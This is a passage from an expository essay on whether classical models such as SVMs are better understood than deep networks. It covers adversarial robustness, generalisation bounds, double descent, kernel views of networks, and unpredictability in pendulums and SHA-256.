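The RBF network was wrong more than half the time, but rarely with high confidence. One would expect this from the formula, because a bump gives a low value to anything far from its centre. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples in this sense.

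The RBF network's result is weaker than it sounds, because a model can avoid confident mistakes by seldom being confident. The network had one RBF unit for each digit, and its average confidence was only 60.6% even on ordinary test images. The paper acknowledges that RBF units generalise poorly, since a unit that recognises an image doesn't recognise it after more than a slight transformation. In attempts to train deep networks of these units, the versions that could resist the attack did badly even on the training data.

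Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) later made more progress in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* by using an ordinary deep network for all but the last layer, which had one RBF unit for each class. The network rejects an input that is too far from every class. With a new loss function, it trained well on handwritten digits and resisted several attacks, though it was slightly less accurate. LeNet5, an early network for reading digits, had already used RBF units in its output layer, but researchers later replaced them with outputs that were easier to train.

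The evidence on SVMs stayed mixed. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) listed them among the many models that evasion attacks easily fool. In a 2021 master's thesis, Wang found that neither linear nor Gaussian SVMs were robust.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, report the opposite from much broader tests. On simple image collections, kernel machines lost accuracy more gradually under attack than neural networks with standard training, and the gap reached 40 percentage points in some tasks. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs, a convolutional network did as well or better, depending on the attack. Yadav and colleagues offer no guarantee that kernel machines are more robust, and they concede that the attacks they used were designed for neural networks.

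On images of Japanese characters, with changes of up to 40/255 in each pixel, they found that a Gaussian SVM kept 16.2% accuracy. Kernel logistic regression, which computes the same kind of weighted sum with the same kernel but uses a different loss and its own settings, kept 73.4%, so nobody could have predicted how either model would fare from the formula alone. People had the smoothness bound in advance, but it was a poor guide to what happened. For a given ‖w‖, the bound gets looser as the bumps get narrower, yet they found that narrower bumps made the machines more robust.

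### Universal approximation

Some people reject the comparison, saying that neural networks are different in kind because they are universal approximators. This means that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. They see an SVM as a simpler object that people can hope to understand.

But RBF networks have the same property. Replacing each value of the target function with a Gaussian-weighted average of the values around it blurs the function slightly, and if the blur is narrow enough, the result is as close to the original as one likes. That average is a sum over infinitely many Gaussian bumps, and an RBF network can approximate it with finitely many bumps placed on a fine grid.

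A weighted sum of Gaussian bumps can approximate any continuous function, whatever the bumps' width. Kernels with this property are called universal. A Gaussian SVM can also reproduce any labels on any set of distinct training points, even random labels. The theory of margins addresses why such a machine can still do well on new inputs.

So neural networks share universal approximation with the classical models in this comparison, but not with linear models like the spam filter, which can't solve even the password problem.

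Universal approximation is a weak property because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the theorem does not establish whether training will find the desired function. Some results for SVMs went further on that question. In *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?*, Steinwart and Scovel (2004) worked out how quickly an SVM's error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could reach as the training data grow. They had to restrict the kinds of data they considered, because no learning method can guarantee a rate for every kind of data.

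### Whether an SVM is equally opaque

The strongest case for calling SVMs equally opaque is the digit classifier with 5,000 support vectors. Nobody can predict its output for an ordinary image or summarize what it has learned in a sentence. Reasons for individual outputs are somewhat easier to find. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a method that lists the support vectors that most influenced a classification, so a user can see which training images the new one resembles. Similarly, a patient could learn that she got her rating because her record resembled those of four particular people.

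Such a list can mislead, though. In the exclusive-or example, the largest contribution was 2.13 but the total was only 0.24, because the terms nearly canceled. With 5,000 terms, the top four may account for very little of the score. Resemblance here also means numerical closeness, which may not match what a doctor would call a similar case.

The bigger difference from deep networks is how much of the learned algorithm is known before training. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) group Gaussian SVMs with nearest-neighbor methods as "case-based reasoning" and put neural networks in a separate family. A Gaussian SVM will always compare the input with stored training examples and add up their weighted votes. Training determines which examples and weights it uses, whereas in a deep network, training also determines what kind of procedure the network follows.

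In the earlier example of a bet against a chess engine, the bettor needed to know whether the engine searched ahead or looked up old positions. If the engine is a Gaussian SVM that scores positions, she knows that it doesn't search. She can work out more from the smoothness bound. Suppose the input has a coordinate for each kind of piece on each square, set to 1 if that piece is there and 0 if not. Moving one pawn to an empty square changes two coordinates, so with g = 0.01 the score can change by at most 0.2‖w‖. If ‖w‖ is below 10, the engine can't score one position at +1 and the other at −1, even if the pawn's move turns a won game into a lost one, so she should look for positions where a single pawn decides the game.

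She could plan her attack before seeing any games, knowing only the kernel and one number, though she would still have to run the engine to find out which of those positions it gets wrong. If the engine used a deep network, she would have to find out what sort of engine it was before she could plan.

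## Whether theory explains classical models better than deep networks

Nobody can predict how a large SVM or a deep network will classify an ordinary digit. If people still understood SVMs better, it may be because they knew why SVMs generalise. By the 1990s, researchers had a theory that gave conditions under which a model that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. Unlike large neural networks, SVMs seemed to meet those conditions.

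### Capacity

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the theory with a buyer who wants to tell good mangoes from bad by their color and softness. Suppose she plots the mangoes she has tasted on those two axes and draws a straight line between the good and the bad. If she has tasted only three, and their points aren't in a row, some line will separate them whichever ones were good. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the line will classify a fourth mango correctly.

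With 1,000 mangoes, a perfect fit means much more. There are 2^1000 ways to label them good or bad, and straight lines can produce fewer than a million of these, so a line is very unlikely to get every mango right by luck.

Capacity measures how flexibly a class of models can fit labels. The best-known version is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For lines in a square, the VC dimension is three, because any four points have some labeling that no line can produce, as in the password problem. For the large spam filter, which weights 10,000 words, it is 10,001.

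Suppose that the training examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. Then, with high probability, every model in the class satisfies

|error on new cases − training error| ≤ c √(d log n / n)

where d is the VC dimension, n is the number of training examples and c is a constant. The limit covers every model in the class at once, so it doesn't matter how training chose one of them. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a class has a guarantee of this kind if and only if its capacity is finite. Counting parameters can be misleading, because the curves sin(ax) have only one parameter, a, but infinite capacity.

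This theory suits the large spam filter well. If the filter is trained on millions of messages, n is far larger than d, so its error on new messages should be close to its training error.

### The margin bound

A Gaussian SVM can fit any labels, so its VC dimension is infinite and the formula above gives no limit. But SVM training favors a wide gap between the classes, which means a small ‖w‖, and one can measure the capacity of just the set of SVMs whose ‖w‖ is at most some number B.

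To do this, toss a coin for each training example and call the result +1 or −1. How closely can a machine's scores match the coins? In the kernel's space, each example is a vector of length 1. If we give the n vectors random signs and add them, they partly cancel, and the sum has an average length of at most √n. The best average match is B/n times that length, so it comes to at most B/√n. This quantity is called the Rademacher complexity. For a machine without the constant b, it leads to the margin bound

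error on new cases ≤ m + 2B/√n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here m is the share of training examples that lie inside the gap or on the wrong side of it, and B has to be set in advance.

If B = 10, δ = 0.01 and m = 0, the bound is 21.5% with 10,000 training examples and 2.2% with a million. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound holds even for the Gaussian kernel, whose space has infinitely many.

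The margin bound limits how many digits the SVM misreads, but not which ones. A post office that ran the SVM on 10,000 new digits could expect no more than about 220 errors, but couldn't use the bound to find them. Two SVMs with the same n, B and m have the same bound but can misread entirely different digits.

The bound also covers only new cases from the same source as the training examples, so it does not apply to images that an attacker has altered.

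### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether capacity could explain why deep networks generalise. They replaced the label of every one of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object, with a random one. A photograph of a frog might now be labelled as a truck, and the labels no longer had any relationship to the photographs. They then trained the same networks with the same settings they had used for the correct labels.

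| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels, even though Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted its settings for the task. Networks could even fit labels on pictures of pure noise.

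A network's capacity depends on which functions it can represent, or at most on which ones training can reach, so it doesn't change with the labels. Inception had the same capacity whether it was trained on true or random labels, but the gap between its training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A limit on this gap that depends only on capacity has to hold in both cases, so it can't be lower than 90 points and doesn't explain why the gap was only 14 with true labels.

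Training can probably reach more than a small part of what the architecture can represent, because in the experiment it found weights that fitted random labels and took only a few times as long as with the true labels. A short proof in the same paper shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, that is 102,352 weights. The small Inception network had 16 times as many.

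Another possible explanation is regularization, which means techniques that discourage a model from fitting noise, such as penalizing large weights. On ImageNet, Inception classified 77.8% of images correctly with the usual techniques and 59.8% without any, while random guessing would get 0.1%. Regularization helped, but the network still generalized well without it.

These results don't contradict the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds whatever the data. A class with too much capacity may still generalise on the data it is actually given, but the theory then doesn't explain why.

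### Kernel machines that fit noise

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, showed that this puzzle also arises for kernel machines, which compute the same weighted sum of similarities as an SVM. They trained kernel machines to fit their training data exactly, on six real datasets of images, speech and text, and the machines still did well on new data. The puzzle is therefore not a good reason to think that people understood SVMs in a way that they didn't understand deep networks.

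On handwritten digits, a Gaussian kernel machine that made no training errors got 1.24% of the test digits wrong. Belkin and colleagues also tested the effect of random labels, using 15,000 training digits. The test error was 2.07% with clean labels and 12.16% when a tenth of the labels were random. No classifier could have got below about 9% with the random labels, because about nine in ten of them were wrong. The machine reproduced every wrong label in its training data, and its test error was still within about three points of the lowest possible.

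The margin bound can't explain this. Fitting a wrong label in the middle of correct ones requires a sharp local bump in the score, and sharp bumps make ‖w‖ large. Belkin and colleagues proved that if the labels are noisy, the norm ‖w‖ of any Gaussian machine that fits them with some margin grows at least as fast as

a · exp(c · n^(1/D))

where D is the number of input coordinates and a and c are constants. The margin bound divides ‖w‖ only by √n, so it eventually gets worse as the data increase, although the machine itself gets better.

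This theorem is weaker at realistic sizes than it appears. With 15,000 images of digits, each with 784 pixels, n^(1/784) is about 1.01 and barely grows as n increases. The experiments are more persuasive. In an artificial task with 50 coordinates, adding 1% label noise multiplied the norm by more than ten but left the test error at about the lowest possible.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the norm predicted test error poorly. They fitted a kernel machine exactly to handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but reduced the error to 0.6%.

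Noisy labels are a further obstacle to any bound on the gap between training and test error. A model that fits them exactly has zero training error, but its test error is at least the noise level, however much data it has. When 80% of the digits have random labels, the lowest possible test error is 72% and guessing gives 90%, so a useful bound would have to fall between the two. Belkin and colleagues knew of no capacity-based bound that was tight enough.

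Theory explained why some SVMs generalise, but not all. People usually trained SVMs with a penalty C that tolerated some errors, and on fairly clean data the margin could be wide. Belkin and colleagues accept that the classical bounds may describe machines trained on data without noise. But a machine with the same formula and kernel falls outside the theory when it fits noisy data exactly. Theory failed to explain the success of overfitted models for kernel machines as well as deep networks, and this gap attracted more attention once networks made such success common.

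Theory can explain the accuracy of some models that fit their training data exactly. The nearest-neighbor method gives each new case the label of the closest training example, so it makes no training errors. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, with enough data, its error rate is at most twice the lowest possible. Their proof didn't rely on limiting the model's capacity, and Belkin and colleagues suspect that kernel machines and perhaps deep networks need a similar approach.

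### Double descent

Classical theory suggests that as a model gets more parameters, its error on new cases should first fall and then rise, because a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and one with too many fits noise. For many models, however, the error starts to fall again once the model has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. This pattern is called double descent, and Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal drew wide attention to it in 2019.

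A model with a single training example shows how it can happen. Suppose the model estimates the temperature from cheap thermometers by multiplying each reading by a weight and adding the results. Its training example is a day when the true temperature was 10 degrees. If it has one thermometer, which wrongly read 1 degree that day, the only weight that fits is 10. On the next 10-degree day the thermometer works properly, and the model predicts 100 degrees, which is further off than the zero that a model with no thermometers would always predict.

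If the model instead has three thermometers, which read 1, 15 and 8 degrees on the training day, infinitely many sets of weights fit that day exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at the weights with the smallest sum of squares, about 0.03, 0.52 and 0.28. If all three thermometers read 10 degrees the next day, the model predicts 8.3. It has three times as many parameters as training examples, yet its error is much smaller than that of the model with one thermometer.

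The error is highest when the model has just enough parameters to fit the data, because few sets of weights then fit it, and those weights may be large. With more parameters, many sets of weights fit the data, and the training procedure can find one with moderate values.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent back to at least 1989 and points out that linear models and random forests show it too. Curth and others, who don't address deep networks, argue that for several classical methods the second descent disappears if one counts the effective number of parameters instead of the raw number. Either way, double descent, which was supposed to make deep networks mysterious, also appears in a model of thermometers simple enough to work through by hand.

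### Networks that behave like kernel machines

For some networks, the connection to kernel machines is more than a resemblance. Let w₀ be a network's weights before training and w its weights afterwards. If training changes the weights only slightly, then

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f lists how much the output changes for a small change in each weight. The right-hand side is a linear model in w. Its inputs are the entries of ∇f, which the starting weights fix before training begins. Training it is therefore the same as training a kernel machine with the kernel

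k(x, x′) = ∇f(x, w₀) · ∇f(x′, w₀)

When a layer is very wide, thousands of units contribute to a change in the output, so each weight needs to move only a little and the approximation can hold throughout training. *Fit without fear* (2021) takes this as evidence that understanding kernel machines is a key to understanding deep learning. An explanation of why kernel machines generalise would then apply to these networks too.

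But in this limit the network's features, the quantities it computes from the input and then weights to produce its output, barely change during training, whereas practical networks learn their features. Wilson gives the example of predicting which way a face is turned. Photographs of two people looking in the same direction can differ in nearly every pixel, so a Gaussian kernel gives them a low similarity. A network can learn features that are similar for both. It may then predict an angle of 60 degrees accurately after training only on quite different angles, whereas the fixed kernel needs many examples close to 60. Wilson considers this ability to learn features the main distinction of neural networks, although researchers have also built kernel machines that learn their kernel.

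How much the learned features matter depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues applied a Gaussian kernel directly to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and got a test error of 46%. Adding a convolutional layer of 32,000 random filters before the kernel reduced the error to 17%, or 15% with regularization. The small Inception network, which learned its filters, had an error of about 14% when trained on the same unaltered pictures. Most of the improvement over raw pixels therefore came from the convolutional design, which the researchers had chosen, and little came from learning the filters. This result comes from one small set of pictures and may not hold for language.

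Training can also change a network's features in useful ways when the labels are meaningless. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks first trained on random labels sometimes did better when later trained on new pictures with real labels, so they had learned something about the pictures. A theory that assumes fixed features cannot explain this.

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) makes a broader claim that covers networks of any width. Its kernel compares how the model responds to two inputs along the whole path that the weights take in training. The paper contrasts this account, in which the weights store and match training examples, with the usual view that networks discover features and are hard to interpret for that reason. However, nobody can write down this kernel until training has finished.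 The chess bettor knew the Gaussian SVM's kernel in advance and could plan her attack from it, but here she would first have to know the path the weights took.

### Counting bits

Another kind of generalization bound depends on the description length of the trained model instead of the capacity of its class. It applies to a deep network as easily as to a spam filter.

Suppose someone picks a model before seeing any data. By a standard inequality, the chance that its error on n training examples is lower than its true error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Training picks the model *after* seeing the data, so we need a limit that holds for all the candidates at once. If a model takes L bits to write down, allow it a chance of δ/2^L of breaking the limit. In a code where no description is the beginning of another, the fractions 1/2^L add up to at most 1, so the chance that any model at all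 breaks its limit is at most δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ/2^L and solving for t gives

error on new cases − training error ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The table shows some values for 10 million training examples and δ = 0.01.

| Model | Bits | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large spam filter, 10,001 numbers of 32 bits | 320,032 | 0.11 |
| Network with 1 million weights, compressed | 1 million | 0.19 |
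| Network that has memorized random yes-or-no labels | at least about 10 million | 0.59 or more |
| Network with 1 million weights of 32 bits, uncompressed | 32 million | 1.05 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a limit of 1.05 on it is useless. If the network can be compressed to 1 million bits without making any training errors, it will get at most 19% of new cases wrong. This guarantee applies to the compressed network, so any training error rate that compression introduces is added to the 19%.

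The network that has memorized random labels can't be compressed as far. Running it on the training examples recovers their labels, so it must contain as much information as 10 million coin tosses. The bound on its error is worse than guessing, and remains so however many examples there are, because the number of bits grows with them. The bound can therefore distinguish a network that learned real labels from one with the same architecture that memorized random ones, which capacity measures could not do.

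Wilson reports that researchers have used this approach to show, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. They needed only the training error and the size of the compressed file.

### Wilson's case against the mystery

Wilson writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He thinks the mistake in classical theory was to restrict which functions a model can represent. One can instead allow almost any function and give the model a mild bias toward simple ones.

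His running example is a polynomial with terms up to x^150. Training penalizes the square of each coefficient, and the penalty increases with the power of x. If it doubles with each power, a coefficient on x^10 is penalized 1,024 times as much as an equally large constant. When the data lie on a line, that line is the exact fit with the smallest penalty, but when they are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher powers to pass through every point. It can fit noise but doesn't overfit simple data, as Zhang and colleagues had found with networks. Wilson and Izmailov also reproduced the experiments with randomly altered labels using Gaussian processes, a classical method based on kernels.

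Networks have no such penalty built in, but Wilson argues that they also favor simple functions, and that larger networks do so more strongly. After training, a larger network can often be compressed into a smaller file than a smaller network can. Wilson's explanation is that for most weight settings that fit the data, small changes to the weights hardly matter, so recording them takes fewer bits. The preference for simple functions doesn't depend much on gradient descent. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found some that fitted the data, and those networks generalized about as well as networks trained in the usual way. Wilson acknowledges that nobody knows exactly why size has this effect.

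Wilson extends the case to language models. In 2024 and 2025, Lotfi and others and Finzi and others adapted the bounds to models with billions of parameters and to text, in which each word depends on the ones before it. Wilson says the bounds can get tighter as models grow and are consistent with the measured relation between a model's size, its training data and its loss. The bounds apply to the average loss in predicting the next token of text similar to the training data, not to how often a model's answers are false.

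The forum post *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* treats deep learning as curve fitting. A reply to it claims that "ALL published bounds are vacuous in practice", which is wrong, since the 16.6% bound is not vacuous. The reply's argument about simplicity is better. Suppose a message is spam if it contains an odd number of words from a secret list of ten. If each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, the rule takes about 133 bits to write down. But if the labels contain even a little noise, researchers believe that finding such rules becomes computationally infeasible as the problem grows, and networks fail at it. Yet networks learned to predict the shapes of proteins, in which scientists had looked for regularities for decades without success. The reply asks what notion of simplicity would make the spam rule complicated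 and proteins simple.

This doesn't affect the bound, which would give an excellent guarantee to anyone who had found the spam rule. But it shows that a function can have a short description and still be hard for a network to learn. Explaining why networks succeed requires knowing which short descriptions training can find, and the bound doesn't cover this.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the newer accounts, which appeal to the simplicity of a single model and call it Occam's razor. The classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a *class* of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that does this for single models. A model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and for any given network, one could invent a language that describes it in one bit. Wilson replies that a translator between programming languages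 takes a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible. That is true of ordinary languages, but a translator for the invented one would have to contain the whole network.

The description-length bound still holds despite this objection, because it requires the language to be fixed before anyone sees the data, which rules out inventing a language around a finished network. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such bounds can be informative, but they object that a bound is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is an assumption about the problem. Wilson appeals to evidence that real data tend to be simple too. But an explanation that relies on the world being simple assumes a lot, and Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that some of the simplicity may come from how people collect and organize data.

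The size of a compressed network can justify confidence in its error rate, but the bound doesn't seem to explain why networks generalise. The reason that training found a compressible network remains partly unknown.

The classical theory has a similar gap, though. It explains why the large spam filter makes about as many errors on new messages as on old ones, but not why adding up weights for single words separates spam from other mail, which depends on how spammers write. The theory of SVMs likewise doesn't explain why closeness in pixels is a good guide to which digit somebody wrote. The classical theory does have an advantage, since one can calculate a spam filter's capacity before training it, but has to train and compress a network to find its length in bits.

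### What a bound can do for one patient

A theory of generalisation is about the learning process and the results it produces on average. Stein and Raidl accordingly list benign overfitting under learning opacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise connect generalisation mainly to how a model learns, and they don't claim that understanding a trained model requires explaining generalisation.

An error bound is of little help to a patient whom the network rated as low-risk. If the bound is 19%, the network should misjudge no more than about 190 of 1,000 patients like her. Knowing this, she may reasonably trust her rating a little more. But another network with the same training error and file size would have the same bound and might rate her as high-risk.

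The compressed file wouldn't tell her much either, since a zipped novel is harder to read than the original.

A generalisation bound can even make an unsafe model look safe. As long as the hospital kept treating asthmatics the same way, the pneumonia model's rule about asthma would fit new records as well as old ones. The model would generalise as the theory predicts, but it would still be dangerous to send an asthmatic home because of its rating.

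## Whether a system can be understood and still be unpredictable

*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* argues that people can understand a system without being able to predict what it will do, and gives pendulums as an example of systems that experts understand but can't predict. A hospital can't identify which patients a model will misjudge from an error bound or by reading the weights of a large network. Many people conclude that nobody understands such a model, but this follows only if understanding a system requires the ability to predict its behavior.

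Pendulums and networks are unpredictable for different reasons, though. Small errors in measuring a system's starting state may grow until the prediction is useless. Someone may know the starting state exactly but have no faster way to find the result than to run the system. Or they may know only how a model is trained, which doesn't tell them what it will learn.

### The double pendulum

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Newton's laws give its equations of motion in a few lines, but two releases from high up that look identical soon lead to different motions.

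In a physics exercise from the University of Toronto, the gap between two such motions is given by f(t)·e^(λt), and a system is chaotic if arbitrarily close starts diverge exponentially. The constant λ is the Lyapunov exponent. In each period of 1/λ, the gap grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. A starting error of one millionth therefore reaches size 1 after about 14 periods (ln 1,000,000). Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely adds only about 7 more periods (ln 1,000).

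*Chaos in a double pendulum* (Shinbrot, Grebogi and colleagues, 1992) reports a λ of about 7.5 per second in experiments, give or take 1.5, and 7.9 in a simulation. At 7.5, each of these periods lasts 0.13 seconds. If we measure the angles in radians, an error of a millionth ruins the prediction in about 1.8 seconds, and the thousandfold improvement adds another 0.9. Predicting ten seconds ahead would require knowing the starting angles to within about 3 × 10⁻³³ radians, which at the end of a 30-centimeter rod is a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus. These times are rough, because λ is an average and a particular error can grow faster or slower.

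People can still say a lot about the pendulum without solving its equations. Suppose the two rods have the same length L and almost no mass, with a mass m at the joint and another at the free end. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the rods' angles from straight down, the potential energy is

−mgL(2 cos θ₁ + cos θ₂)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The lower rod can't turn over unless the total energy is at least −mgL, which is the potential energy when the upper rod hangs down and the lower one points up. Turning the upper rod over takes even more. If someone releases both rods from rest at the same angle θ, the total energy is −3mgL cos θ. So neither rod can ever turn over unless cos θ is below one third, which means a release from above about 70.5 degrees. Friction only removes energy, so the conclusion holds for a real pendulum too.

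The caption to UNLV's *A long-exposure photograph illustrating the double pendulum and chaos* adds that slightly different starting conditions produce tracks that differ wildly in detail but are similar in character, and that friction always brings the pendulum to rest eventually, hanging straight down. It would be odd to say that people don't understand the pendulum when they know why their predictions of it fail, how soon they fail, and what the pendulum can't do.

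### What is missing for a trained network

People may still understand neural networks less well than they understand pendulums. A network's weights and inputs are exact numbers in a file, so there is no measurement error. Anyone with the file can run the network and see what it does, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. If a chatbot picks its words partly at random, the random draws must also be recorded. A copy of a pendulum is less useful for prediction because it would start from a slightly different position. Predicting a network's output without running the network requires a simpler way to work out the result.

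Growing errors and missing shortcuts are separate problems, as an example from Stein and Raidl can show. Biologists use the rule

xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ)

to model how the size of a population in one generation affects the next, where r is the growth rate. With r = 4, a start of 0.51 leads to 0.530 after ten generations, but a start of 0.52 leads to 0.996.

If we write the starting value as sin²θ, each generation doubles the angle, because 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). This gives a shortcut, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ), which we can use to calculate the tenth generation without calculating the nine before it. But any error in the angle also doubles each generation and is 1,024 times as large after ten, so the shortcut doesn't help someone who has measured the population badly. The large spam filter has the opposite problem, because its inputs are exact but most messages require computing the whole sum.

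People may understand a system well even when there is no shortcut to predicting what it will do. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that turns any file into a string of 256 bits, which people use to check that nobody has altered the file. Its designers published every step, and cryptographers can explain what the steps are for. The designers wanted the output to be unpredictable, so changing one letter of the file changes about half the bits, and nobody knows how to tell which ones without running the procedure.

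So being unable to predict a system doesn't imply that we don't understand it, as pendulums and SHA-256 both show. Unpredictability is still some evidence that we don't understand a system. Someone who knows a system's algorithm can often anticipate what it will do, as a bettor can when she knows that a chess engine looks only three turns ahead. If she can't anticipate anything, she probably doesn't know the algorithm. But she could know the whole SHA-256 algorithm and still be unable to predict any bit of its output.

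### Consequences without calculation

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations. This standard is less demanding than point prediction. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, says the idea came from the physicist Werner Heisenberg and that Richard Feynman also endorsed it.

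Someone who pictures the gas in a sealed box as molecules bouncing off the walls can see, without calculating anything, that heating it will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt and Dieks contrast a theory like this with an oracle that predicts every observation correctly but gives no idea how. They don't count the oracle as a scientific theory.

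The neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli (2015) use nearly the same test in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*. Chirimuuta reports that they would hesitate to say people understood how the brain produces behavior if people could predict that behavior only by simulating the whole circuit. They add that researchers don't even have an agreed benchmark for understanding an artificial network.

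| System | What people can say without exact calculation | What they have to run it to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | Neither rod turns over after a low release, and nearby releases diverge | Where the rods point after ten seconds |
| Gaussian SVM | Very similar inputs get similar scores, and far from the data the score approaches a constant | How it classifies an ordinary handwritten digit |
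| Language model | It gives every possible next token a probability, and it tends to do better when the right answer is common text | Whether it can multiply two ten-digit numbers |

The pendulum easily passes this test. The Gaussian SVM also passes if we consider only its formula, but when the SVM is large, the consequences that people can recognize are of little help in understanding how it classifies digits.

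Whether a language model meets the criterion depends on what we take the theory to be. We can recognize some consequences of its training objective, like the one McCoy and others drew about counting 29 letters and 30, but few consequences of its weights and arithmetic without running the model. Regular users can anticipate much more, for example that a chatbot will answer a French question in French. But they learned this by watching chatbots, and the criterion concerns the consequences of a theory, so their familiarity doesn't satisfy it.

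However, failing the criterion doesn't prove that people lack understanding. A review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that meeting the criterion is enough to make a theory intelligible, but a theory might also be intelligible in some other way. SHA-256 is arguably such a case. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) also holds that whether a theory meets the criterion depends on context and can change over time. So a language model whose weights are unintelligible to today's researchers might become intelligible to later ones with better concepts or more practice.

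### Gases and networks

Zakai agrees that people understand a single double pendulum, but he thinks a network is more like a large collection of particles. Physicists knew how single particles move before they had statistical mechanics, which explains how vast numbers of them behave together.

Statistical mechanics relies on special features of gases. The University of Oxford's *Thermodynamics lecture 14* assumes a large, fixed number of parts that move independently and are identical, so swapping two of them changes nothing. Averages are then extremely reliable. A liter of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half of the box, the number in the left half typically differs from half the total by about six parts in a trillion. A physicist can therefore ignore the individual molecules and work with temperature and pressure.

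Lillicrap and Kording had already argued in 2019 that the analogy with a gas fails for brains. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry the effects of events as far back as the animal's birth.

The same objection seems to apply to learned weights. In the small spam filter, "free" has a weight of 2.0 and "meeting" a weight of −1.0. Swapping them lowers the probability of spam for a message containing only "free" from 0.73 to 0.12. A network resembles a gas more closely before training, when its weights are random draws and it makes no difference on average which weight got which draw. This helps explain why theory works best for very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training.

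A system can still have a useful middle-level description even if its parts aren't interchangeable. Rewiring a few transistors at random would probably break a processor, yet engineers describe processors very well in terms of adders and memory cells. The three-step description of the password network doesn't average over anything either. So the objection counts against treating weights statistically, but not against looking for a learned algorithm.

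Lillicrap and Kording also apply their argument about compactness to the brain, but they accept that an approximate middle-level model might still be useful, for example to predict eye movements. Their objection to the gas analogy doesn't support the view that understanding one unit is enough, because if the parts of a network aren't interchangeable, there is more to learn about how they work together than there is for a gas.

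### Why training is hard to anticipate

Nobody can run a trained model before training, because its weights don't exist yet. Stein and Raidl compare training to the motion of a physical system, where the weights are its state, the learning algorithm is its law of motion and the training data are its environment. If researchers have the code, the settings and the data, they have a complete description of this system. Stein and Raidl argue that people still struggle to understand it because of its starting weights, its feedback and its sensitivity to the data.

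Researchers draw the starting weights at random, and the distribution they draw from matters more than the exact values. Glorot and Bengio found that some distributions leave many units saturated, meaning their activation function is nearly flat and their weights barely change. For a logistic unit, the slope is 0.25 when its summed input is 0 but about 0.000045 when it is 10, so the same error signal changes its weights about 5,500 times more slowly at 10. With one activation function, the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. He and others trained a network successfully from one distribution, but it failed to train at all from another that differed in a single parameter.

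Stein and Raidl conclude that researchers have few principled guidelines and often have to guess, but He and others worked out which distribution of initial weights would keep signals about the same size from layer to layer. If each layer shrinks a signal by a factor of 0.7, then after 30 layers the signal is more than 40,000 times smaller, so it isn't surprising that one parameter can decide whether training works. This qualitative understanding of training let people choose better initial weights in advance.

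The change in each of a network's weights depends on all the other weights and affects how they change next. Predator and prey populations depend on each other in a similar way. Stein and Raidl suggest that this feedback may be why nobody has a manageable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers have to run experiments instead, but they may favor the results they hope for, measure little besides performance, use badly defined concepts and rely on statistical tests whose assumptions don't hold. Some published findings have proved impossible to reproduce.

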